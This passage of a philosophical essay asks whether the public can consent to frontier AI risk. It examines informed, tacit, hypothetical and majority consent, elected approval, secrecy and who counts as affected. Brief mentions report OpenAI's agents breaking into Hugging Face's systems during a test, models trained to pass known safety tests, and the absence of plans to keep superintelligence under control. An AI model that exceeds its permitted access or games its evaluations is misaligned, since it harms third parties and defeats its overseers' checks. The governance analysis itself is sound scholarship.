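Better publicity could fill some of the gaps in information and understanding. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that this is enough for a new technology, because the information a rational person would need may not exist. In a drug trial, doctors usually know at least what kinds of harm are possible. This difference doesn't seem decisive, because a volunteer in the first human trial of a drug can validly agree to an unknown danger if the doctors tell her that it is unknown. People could accept or refuse frontier AI on the same terms if someone told them honestly how much the experts disagree.

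It is much harder to give the public a way to refuse or withdraw. A volunteer who drops out of a drug trial escapes the danger, and the trial goes on without her. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* includes the ability to stop in its definition of a genuine experiment, and *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* adds that people may be able to withdraw from one. OpenAI stopped its own training runs in 2026, but the public had no means of stopping them. Hugging Face had not volunteered for the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Stopping also cannot undo the publication of a model's weights or human extinction.

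Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains that medicine also differs from engineering in its purpose. Patients rarely dispute that curing disease is worthwhile, so a doctor can propose a treatment and let them accept or refuse it. People do dispute what a new technology is for. Asveld quotes opponents of 3G phone masts who considered the new masts a luxury because the existing ones were "more than sufficient" for messages. If people could only have accepted or rejected a finished plan, they would have had no say on whether anyone needed the masts. For frontier AI, this means asking people about the purpose as well as the danger before a developer has spent the money. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to medicine, but that each individual should have less power to decide the result.

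### A veto for everyone

Explicit individual consent means that each person who would bear a risk says yes to it. About two billion of the people at risk from frontier AI are children, who cannot give informed consent, so someone else would have to decide for them. Suppose that problem were solved and each person had only a one in a billion chance of refusing. If they decided independently, the chance that all eight billion would agree would be about 1 in 3,000.

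A rule of unanimous consent gives every person a veto, and Häggström, a critic of the AI companies, rejects it for this reason. He argues that it would prohibit any project that affects many people and would have stopped the technological progress that made societies rich. He suggests that the nearest parallel may be geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, which would also affect virtually everyone. Hansson, whom he quotes, would not call any weaker rule "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The medical standard of informed consent is therefore impossibly strict when applied to a whole public, and weakening it would make it a different standard.

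Limiting the veto to risks of mass death would spare ordinary factories and roads, but a single person could still close a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to make vaccines. The veto would also invite extortion, since the last holdout could demand payment for consenting. It protects people from what others do to them only by giving each person control over everyone else, and a person who wanted the project's benefits would have no matching power to make it go ahead.

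### Consent by conduct

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their actions or their silence. John Locke relied on it in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to explain why people who have never sworn allegiance must obey a government. He thought that anyone who owns land in its territory, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has tacitly consented. By the same reasoning, people would consent to the risk of AI by using chatbots, or by continuing to live in a country that lets companies build them.

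The philosopher A. John Simmons agrees that silence can be consent. If the chairman of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, those who stay quiet have accepted it. But Simmons says that people must know their consent is at issue, have a reasonable period in which to object, know when it ends, and be able to object easily and without serious consequences. Living in a country doesn't meet these conditions, because most residents don't know that they are consenting to anything and can object only by leaving. David Hume had earlier compared treating residence as consent to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. If a risk is global, people can't escape it even by leaving their country.

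Using a chatbot does not show consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe. A user agrees to the terms of use, but she would face the same risk if she never opened the chatbot, so her use does not reveal whether she accepts that risk. She may think building frontier AI is reckless and still want help with a letter, just as people who drive to work may favour strict limits on emissions. Even if her use did count as consent, it could not bind people who have never used AI.

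### Paid to take the risk

People sometimes show that they accept a danger by taking money for it. Builders of tall towers may earn more than builders of bungalows, and economists use such differences to estimate how much money people will accept for a small added chance of death. If workers take an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, employers pay $10 million for each expected death. At the same rate, a developer would have to pay eight billion people a total of $8 trillion for a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

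A construction worker's wage is evidence that she consents to the job's risks, because she could have turned the job down. But if people would be paid whether or not they agreed to a risk, the payment is only compensation, and accepting it doesn't show that they consent. The same applies to free chatbots and to any AI profits that companies might share. Such payments could still make the exposure less unfair, which is why Nozick took them seriously. Wages are also a poor guide to how much compensation a risk calls for, since people who badly need money will accept less. A developer that set payments by what people would accept could buy the agreement of the world's poorest people for very little money.

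Employees of the AI companies come closest to consenting to the risk. They know more about the danger than most people, are paid well and can resign. But they can accept the risk only for themselves, and they would still face it if they resigned.

### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash, but not when the patient is awake and can be asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Good reasons to accept a proposal may support it, but the imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

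The result also depends on assumptions about the people in question. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it at once carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which gives his limit of about 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent. People who cared only about life expectancy would agree to any risk below these limits.

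Few actual people think like that. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and he also models more risk-averse people. In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, he agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out, such as wanting the world not to end. Aaronson's limit was only 2 per cent. A developer could choose whichever of these imagined people would say yes.

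Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling proposals out than for approving them. If no reasonable person in a group could accept a risk on the terms offered, the developer cannot justify the risk to that group. But showing that a reasonable person could accept it does not entitle the developer to consent on behalf of real people who might refuse.

### Consent by majority

Under collective consent, a group's agreement, usually by majority, counts as the agreement of all its members. Van de Poel reaches a version of this idea by treating new technology as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and dangers from past use. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. After fifty years, nuclear power was no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years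 still was. Every frontier model seems experimental almost by definition, because it is close to the limit of what anyone has operated.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in the 1980s that engineers experiment on society and need its informed consent. Because engineers often cannot identify everyone at risk, Martin and Schinzinger proposed two substitutes: wide publicity in understandable language, and consent from a group that represents people with similar interests, concerns and exposure. Van de Poel asks whether the group's members must all agree. If they must, one person can again veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result counts as informed consent.

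His own framework has 16 conditions, derived from the principles of medical ethics. He requires approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" instead of individual consent. He recognises that a majority could then demand unacceptable sacrifices from a minority, so he adds protections. Those who bear the risk must be able to influence the experiment, including the decision to stop it, and must be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, hazards and benefits must be fairly distributed, and harm must be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

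Most of these protections disappear if the harm is extinction. Nobody can withdraw or receive compensation, and a government cannot shield the vulnerable from something that kills everyone. People could still influence the decision and share the benefits, but the minority loses much of what van de Poel offers it in exchange for its veto. His advice to introduce technology gradually and learn from mistakes works well for failures that start small, such as a model that gives bad medical advice, but not if the first serious failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

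A majority vote also takes away each person's power to refuse for herself. If 60 per cent of 200 million voters approve a risky model, the other 80 million bear the danger against their will. Losing a vote is usually tolerable because the losers can win the next one and reverse the policy, but a catastrophe would make that impossible. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that majority rule itself rests on everyone having agreed to it at least once. Citizens of one country can perhaps claim such an agreement, but humanity as a whole has never agreed to decide anything by majority.

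Häggström accepts these losses but still asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and he wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met. He is concerned about more than the danger of extinction. He expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to upset every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without clear democratic consent.

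### The people who die waiting

Suppose a government halts frontier AI for five years, and a woman with motor neurone disease dies in the third. If AI would have produced a treatment in time, the halt led to her death, and nobody asked for her consent. The symmetry objection is that people whom advances in AI would save have not agreed to the delay, just as others have not agreed to the risk.

Bostrom's work shows the scale of the objection. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which comes to 62 million a year and 310 million over a five-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved only a tenth of them, 31 million people would die because of the halt. Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence is also risky, because a world without it has dangers of its own, some of which are likely to grow. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have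 the most to gain from moving quickly. A healthy majority that votes for delay may therefore be taking away the best chance that worse-off people have.

Bostrom's argument is about life expectancy, but it creates a serious problem for anyone who treats consent as a requirement. If a decision that gravely affects people's survival needs the consent of all of them, halting AI needs it just as building AI does. Neither could get everyone's consent, so the requirement rules out both and gives no basis for choosing between them.

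The usual reply is that imposing a harm differs from withholding a benefit. Philippa Foot described a driver hurrying to rescue five people from a rising tide who finds another man trapped on the only road. The driver may not run him over, even though the five will drown. On this view, a developer whose model kills people has killed them, whereas someone who declines to build a model has left people to die of diseases she did not cause. The view holds that people have a right not to be killed but no right to be saved by means that endanger strangers.

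Several objections weaken this reply:

- Some philosophers deny that the difference matters in itself. James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who, with the same plan, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. The second man seems no better than the first.
- A government that halts AI does more than withhold a benefit. It stops other people from providing one, and someone who blocks an ambulance can hardly say that he merely failed to help.
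- Many who accept the distinction would set it aside if enough lives were at stake, and hundreds of millions might be enough.
- In Foot's case the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, but a dying patient may both bear the risk from AI and benefit from it.

The ambulance objection, which looks the most damaging, assumes that the ambulance is entitled to proceed. If the driver is about to run over a bystander, someone who blocks his path does not wrong the patient in the back. Whether a halt wrongs the people AI might save therefore depends on whether developers were entitled to impose the risk. The distinction between imposing and withholding can't settle that alone. On McCarthy's sliding scale, the answer depends on how large the risk is and how much good comes from imposing it.

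The overlap between those at risk and those who benefit supports Bostrom's comparison with surgery, but even a desperate patient's wish for an operation does not entitle the surgeon to operate on the other patients.

Even without the distinction, the symmetry objection is not an argument for building as fast as possible. Even if AI would otherwise have ended all death on its first day, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of the eight billion people now living. If every death counts equally, the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models, waiting is often the best choice, typically for a few years at most if the initial risk is substantial, and in many cases for a short time after the system exists but before full deployment, when he expects safety research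 to advance fastest. The interests of the dying do weigh against an indefinite ban, and a government that imposes a halt owes those people a justification too.

### Who argues from consent

The argument has moved from philosophy journals into public debate. In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of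 extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Russell and Coxon both complained that someone else was staking people's lives, though neither used the word "consent" in these remarks. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of "tyranny" for building the technology "without the permission or consent of the people". It recalls that Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason was that in other people's place, he would wonder why OpenAI's leaders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI's board has no members elected this way. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban it proposes.

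Some of these arguments don't depend on consent. In a Truthdig article's hypothetical, a fertiliser company announces that its new compound might kill everyone in North America, and the question is why the authorities would not step in at once. They surely would, because the risk is outrageous, even if the company held a vote. The article also cites unfavourable surveys as evidence that the public would probably vote to end the whole AI enterprise if it could. People can dislike a product without wanting to forbid it, so the surveys are weak evidence that the public has refused consent.

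In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to letting a majority decide what other people may use. If a mostly Catholic town voted on every building, a Muslim minority might never get a mosque. He thinks it equally wrong to ban chatbots because more people hate them than like them. But he makes an exception for existential risks that citizens "never signed up for", and compares control over the most dangerous uses of AI with control over whether one's neighbours may have nuclear weapons. This seems the right place to draw the line. People don't need their neighbours' permission to write letters with a chatbot, but their enjoyment of it doesn't justify a developer in building a model that might kill those neighbours.

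### Requirement, ideal or wrong test?

Consent cannot be a strict requirement, because unanimity is out of reach and insisting on it would forbid halting frontier AI as well as building it. None of the substitutes for unanimous consent gives each person a medical patient's power to avoid a danger by refusing it.

Van de Poel concludes that informed consent is too specific and too narrow a principle for new technology. One alternative, suggested by the regulation of other hazards, is for officials to set a maximum risk and enforce it without asking everyone exposed. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such a limit might protect people better than a vote would. But somebody has to choose it, and Asveld explains why experts should not do so alone.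 Estimating a risk is largely a technical matter, although experts' assumptions affect the result. Engineers have no special authority on whether the risk is worth taking, which is a moral question.

Consent therefore makes most sense as an ideal that procedures can approach. A public comes closer to consenting if people learn of a risk before the developer takes it, can change the terms, can stop the project by refusing, and can later change their minds. A developer that pauses on its own initiative and tells the public afterwards meets none of these conditions, even if the pause is wise. A well-informed vote before training begins could meet the first three, and the fourth for as long as the model can be withdrawn. The vote would still expose a minority to the risk against its will, so even overwhelming approval would not excuse a developer from keeping the risk low.

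## Is approval by an elected government enough?

Van de Poel proposed replacing individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies. In most wealthy countries, the elected legislature and government are already such bodies. If they allow a company to train a frontier model, perhaps the company needs no further permission, and anyone who objects should try to change the government at the next election.

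### The case for leaving it to government

Large societies rarely ask each person's consent before exposing them to a danger. Legislatures decide how fast people may drive, which medicines pharmacists may sell and how close to houses a company may store explosives. People who opposed a risk still have to live with it, but they had the same vote as everyone else. Elected politicians can also hire experts and weigh AI against other aims, such as health care and defence, which few citizens have time to do for every hazard.

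The law also starts from a presumption of liberty, so people in a free country don't need permission to do what the law does not forbid. A developer that obeys the law can say that Congress had the power to stop it and has not done so.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that AI does not need such participation to be legitimate, and that participation overlaps with what existing institutions do. He also argues that it uses up resources, which leads to injustices, that it creates moral problems of its own, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters want to correct.

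Himmelreich's claim about legitimacy matters most here, and *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind it. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It can be justified where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively and involves them in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. For example, a court that uses software to help sentence people coerces them, but it did so before it had the software. He attributes pervasive effects to the underlying structure of society.

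Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that nobody can separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it. They agree that participation is costly and would involve representative groups instead of everyone. They add that real control would include the option to refuse a system's development, an option that people invited to help design AI often lack.

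Himmelreich's argument works best for software that an existing institution adopts and is weaker for catastrophic risk. If a frontier model killed millions of people, the effect would be very pervasive, and it would be odd to attribute the deaths to the structure of society. His point about overlap also assumes that some institution already makes the decision, but no US institution has the general task of deciding whether a company may train a frontier model.

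Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and he does not conclude that governments should leave companies alone. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly favours indirect democratic oversight, because broad participation would place a heavy burden on citizens. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but argue that several common objections rest on misconceptions. Much of this dispute is about how many people should take part. Himmelreich's standard is already demanding, and the unpublished framework for Trump's June order does not seem to meet it.

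### What OpenAI proposes

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its own plan for elected government to take charge. The company writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It asks Congress to require risk assessments, annual outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with enforceable penalties. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable ones before their public release.

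Under the proposal, developers would still decide whether to train and release a model. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine how developers use powerful models internally and send CAISI their findings. Developers would not need approval to begin a training run. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

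OpenAI has an interest in this outcome, since it would avoid a veto, an open-ended delay and a different set of rules in each state. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, because a new and understaffed agency could hold up safe models for months. The plan would also place burdens on OpenAI, including legal liability for severe harm. OpenAI wants CAISI's findings to inform policymakers' decisions about the pace of development, and Congress could use them to pass a law that slows it, but the blueprint contains no procedure for slowing development. Until Congress created one, developers would still decide whether to build a model, under rules set by elected politicians for how to examine it.

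### Does silence authorise anything?

The philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted, roughly, if an authority has considered whether to allow it and decided to do so. A developer that says "this is legal" has shown only weak permission, but it needs strong permission to claim that the public has authorised its work.

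Congress has not clearly decided whether companies may build frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would have required advanced developers to undergo outside audits and report incidents. House leaders control the schedule, so the absence of a vote does not show that a majority opposed a bill. Members may have thought existing law was enough, disagreed about the remedy or never studied the question. The US Supreme Court has warned against treating congressional inaction as approval, because "several equally tenable inferences may be drawn" from it.

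Legislators' silence is even weaker evidence of consent if they don't know what they would be consenting to. In Simmons's example of the meeting, people who stay quiet accept the chairman's proposal only if they know what it is. OpenAI concedes in its blueprint that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. It calls this potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that after the November elections, Democratic committee leaders in the House were relying on a request that five frontier companies report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Legislators who depend on companies for such information can hardly have approved risks that the companies haven't disclosed.

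Lobbying is a weaker objection. Every regulated industry lobbies, and companies often know things that legislators need to know. Lobbying becomes a problem when companies that would profit can easily reach legislators and people who would bear the risk cannot, or when nobody checks the companies' figures. For example, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's claim that replacing state AI laws with a single federal rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. But the industry does not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

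For most activities, weak permission should be enough. A vote on every new product would lead to what Masley calls "homogenizing" democracy, rather than a pluralist kind that lets people with different values live together. The presumption of liberty also has a practical basis, because courts can deal with many harms afterwards. A baker who poisons a customer has to pay damages, and the prospect of paying makes other bakers careful. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so this reason for letting people act first does not apply to catastrophic risks, and a developer that imposes one needs strong permission.

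### Ministers and votes

A legislature can give strong permission itself or let officials give it.

| Form | What somebody has decided | Who answers for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Perhaps nothing | Nobody in particular | No federal law requires a licence to train a frontier model |
| Decision by a minister or agency under a statute | Whether this case meets the statute's criteria | The official, to the legislature and the courts | The Commerce Department lifted its export control on Fable 5 |
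| Explicit vote | Whether to allow an activity, or on what terms | Each legislator who voted | The European Parliament voted for the AI Act |

Delegation makes sense because a legislature cannot study every model, but it can set criteria, such as a maximum risk, for officials to apply. An official's decision then carries the legislature's authority, but only for the purpose the legislature had in mind. Congress created export controls mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. When the Commerce Department used an export control in a way that shut down two models for everybody, including Americans, it made a decision that Congress had not clearly delegated to it.

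The US Supreme Court tightened the limits on agency power in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. An agency may therefore have to show that Congress gave it the power to stop a frontier AI model, even though a developer needs no authorisation to build one.

An explicit vote is the clearest form of authorisation, but it settles only the question that legislators voted on. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and deals with transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress passed it, legislators would have decided that these developers must accept scrutiny, but would not necessarily have considered whether anyone should build the models. Voters came a little closer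 to that question in November 2026, when they passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Those votes may make frontier AI harder to build in some places, but a community can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use and have no view on the models inside. The UK Parliament's approval of reactor designs is closer to a vote on a particular hazardous technology.

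### What an election leaves out

Political philosophers disagree about why winning an election gives anyone the right to decide for others, and their answers imply different requirements for a government that permits frontier AI.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy has authority because it publicly treats people as equals. People disagree about what justice requires, and their judgement tends to favour their own interests and experience. Anyone who imposes a view on the rest therefore treats their judgement as inferior. When everyone has an equal say, even those who lose a vote can see that they are being treated as equals.

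An equal say requires an equal vote, a fair chance to influence what the government considers, and a fair chance to learn what is at stake. The major developers dealt directly with the White House while officials wrote the June order, and people with no stake in the companies had no comparable access. Christiano also thinks a majority loses its authority if it denies some people the vote or their basic rights. It is hard to say whether a majority crosses that limit by exposing a minority to a risk of extinction. The majority would be taking the same risk itself, unlike a majority that puts a toxic factory in a poor district.

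Philip Pettit holds that people are free if nobody dominates them, which is the idea Maheshwari and Nyholm apply to risk. An elected state can dominate people too, so he argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that citizens must share control over it as equals. Elections give them part of that control, but they also need ways to contest particular decisions, such as courts and ombudsmen. Under good institutions, a person who loses should be able to attribute the result to bad luck, because she has no reason to think that someone else's unchecked will decided it. A resident who loses a planning appeal can see it that way if the hearing was fair, but not if she finds out that the builder and the mayor settled the matter privately.

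Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, extend this idea to private AI developers. They call an arrangement contestable if outsiders can challenge decisions and get a response. They doubt that companies can achieve this by inviting the public to deliberate, because the companies usually choose the questions and the participants, and decide what happens to the answers. They argue that contestability depends on people's capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information.

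Frontier developers do poorly on all of these. Protesters in San Francisco have placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which Cohen and Suzor cite as activism outside official channels. Someone who objects to a training run has no obvious official channel and nothing on the street to obstruct. Powers are not separate when OpenAI writes its own safety framework and then decides whether it has complied. Even an overseer with some independence may not help if the company can ignore it. Stanger recalls that Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. As for information, METR and Redwood Research could report weaknesses in OpenAI's systems only because the company gave them access.

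Cohen and Suzor write mainly about how companies deploy AI, where people can notice a mistake and demand a correction. A challenge over a catastrophic risk has to come earlier, and the work has to stop until the challenge is resolved. Under German administrative law, a formal objection to an official decision generally has "suspensive effect", which means the authorities may not carry out the decision until the objection is resolved, although the law allows exceptions. A similar rule for training runs would let objectors pause a run. It would also let a rival company delay a safe model by filing weak objections, so a court or regulator would need to dismiss those quickly.

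In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions to the community as a whole. A bank that explains a refused loan only to the applicant has not met this duty, because other people cannot tell whether it treats applicants fairly in general. A government that permitted a frontier model would likewise have to publish its reasons, including its estimate of the danger and why it thought the benefits justified the risk.

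### When the reasons are secret

Publishing everything could increase the danger. A detailed report on how a model can break into a power grid might show others how to do it, and developers who know the exact questions in a safety test can train a model to pass. The National Security Agency therefore has good grounds to classify at least some of the tests it uses under the June order. This complicates Lazar's view, because people most need an explanation when the danger is greatest, which is also when an explanation may do the most harm.

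The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can accept secrecy about a particular matter if they can openly debate the policy of secrecy. For example, a parliament can pass a public law on secret search warrants, even though the police do not announce each warrant in advance. By this standard, keeping the test questions secret is defensible if somebody has publicly justified it. The secrecy of the framework that implements the order is much harder to defend, because an attacker gains little from knowing how a developer submits a model, how long officials have to examine it or who may appeal. Stanger objects that the arrangement offers no appeal at all.

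Officials might answer that some rules are sensitive too, because a threshold shows which abilities they fear most. They could then publish the framework without the thresholds and show those only to people they trust. Some congressional committees read intelligence that the public may not see. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent people barred from seeing the evidence against them. In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic no specific details of its security concern, so even the company had little to contest.

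Such arrangements could largely satisfy Pettit if the people with access could overturn a bad decision. Christiano could accept them if elected representatives controlled the secret part on everyone's behalf. They would not fully satisfy Lazar, because ordinary citizens would have to take insiders' word that the officials had good reasons. OpenAI's blueprint would also let developers remove trade secrets from their public safety reports. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy than security, because it protects a company's profits from competitors rather than the public from an attack.

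### A president who won't slow down

At the end of 2026, the United States was close to a situation in which an elected president refuses to slow AI while surveys show that most citizens want more caution. National Law Review reports that the administration had opposed binding AI safety mandates and that surveys found widespread public concern. In November, voters gave the opposition Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

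Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to address AI policy. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not what they wanted done, so a voter worried about her electricity bill and another worried about human extinction could have given the same answer.

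The new majorities cannot overrule the president with a majority vote alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) explains. The firm adds that the president's existing AI policies did not need new legislation and that the election does not rescind them. Congress can still investigate them or withhold money.

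On a strictly electoral view, the president is entitled to decide until his term ends. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. People who answer a survey have usually heard no evidence and bear no responsibility for the result. Anyone who thinks surveys should override a president who refuses to slow AI must also accept that they should override the next president if he wants to slow it and the public does not.

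Christiano's view gives the public's wishes more weight. In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argued that citizens should choose a society's aims and leave politicians and experts to find the means. How much risk of extinction to accept in return for faster medical progress is largely a question of aims. The president should therefore follow the citizens on it, although a survey is only rough evidence of what they would choose after thinking it over. The president's claim to speak for them is stronger the more the candidates debated AI risk during the campaign. Christiano's principle also counts against the Senate's part in sustaining a veto, because Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, elects as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

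Pettit would ask whether citizens can challenge the refusal. In the United States this is difficult, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A developer could challenge a presidential ban on its model in court, but if the president does nothing, the people at risk may have no decision to challenge. Pettit also expects a state to protect its citizens from domination by private parties. By that standard, a president who leaves the developers unchecked has failed in part of his job, even if he was fairly elected and the models turn out to be safe.

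By Lazar's standard, the president could be justified in resisting majority opinion if he properly explained his reasons. He might argue that slowing US development would let China build the same models with fewer precautions. That could be a good reason, but people could assess it only if he also said how dangerous he thought the models were and why he expected China to take fewer precautions.

None of these views implies that a government must follow a survey. But winning the election is enough to make the president's decision legitimate only on the strictly electoral view, which is hardest to defend when the decision could prevent any later election from reversing it.

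### Who counts as the public?

Even a perfect US election would leave out most of the people at risk. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, when the world had about 8.2 billion inhabitants:

155 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.9 per cent

Roughly 77 million people, or 0.9 per cent of humanity, voted for the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. Even if every American had voted, including children, nearly 96 per cent of humanity would have had no part in the choice.

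The "boundary problem" is political theorists' term for the question of who belongs to the group that makes a decision. A vote cannot solve it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. One answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended a sweeping version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He noticed that the simple version is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. To avoid this, he included everyone whom any possible decision might affect. His version implies that almost everybody in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

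A worldwide vote would be absurd for a decision about a town library. It is much more plausible for a frontier model, because the danger reaches everyone. The principle that everyone who might be affected should have a say also includes those who might benefit, so a patient in Lagos who hopes for a cure could object to an American decision to halt AI. But a worldwide vote isn't practical at present, and many governments would tell their citizens how to vote. Goodin considered more modest alternatives, including compensation for outsiders whom a state's decisions harm, but compensation would be useless if humanity went extinct.

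The rival answer is that only people subject to a law need a say in making it. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state that forces people to obey owes them a justification, which includes giving them a part in the decision. If an American model endangers a farmer in Kenya, that does not make him subject to American law, so on this principle Congress could allow the model without asking him. He might still have the complaints that McCarthy or Pettit describe, but he could not claim a democratic right to take part.

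Abizadeh himself uses the principle to include more people. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state must give foreigners a say in them. The same reasoning would apply to the export control on Fable 5, which targeted foreign nationals everywhere. The Kenyan farmer could then demand a say when the US government keeps a chatbot from him, but not when it lets a company endanger his life. The principle therefore cannot be a complete account of who deserves a say.

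Future people are harder to include. They cannot vote or answer a consultation, and extinction would prevent them from existing. It is unclear whether a decision can affect the interests of people who never exist because of it. On a narrow reading of the all-affected principle, people born into a world that humans no longer control would count, but people who were never born because of extinction would not. Abizadeh's principle is hard to apply to future people for a different reason. They will have to obey some of today's laws but are not subject to them yet.

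Some countries appoint officials to speak for future generations. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for this purpose in 2008, and Wales created a similar post under a 2015 law. The Welsh commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. An official like this could make a government consider the distant future before it approved a frontier model. But future people cannot dismiss a representative who misjudges their interests. Both sides of the AI debate also claim to speak for them, one citing the risk of extinction and the other the diseases that AI might end.

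### A say across borders

People in other countries can have a say in a government's decision even though they can't vote in its elections. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, covers projects that are likely to cause significant harm across a border, including nuclear power stations. A government considering such a project must notify the countries the project may affect no later than it informs its own public. It must give people in those countries an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one its own citizens have. It must also consult their governments and take due account of the results in its final decision, but the other countries cannot veto the project.

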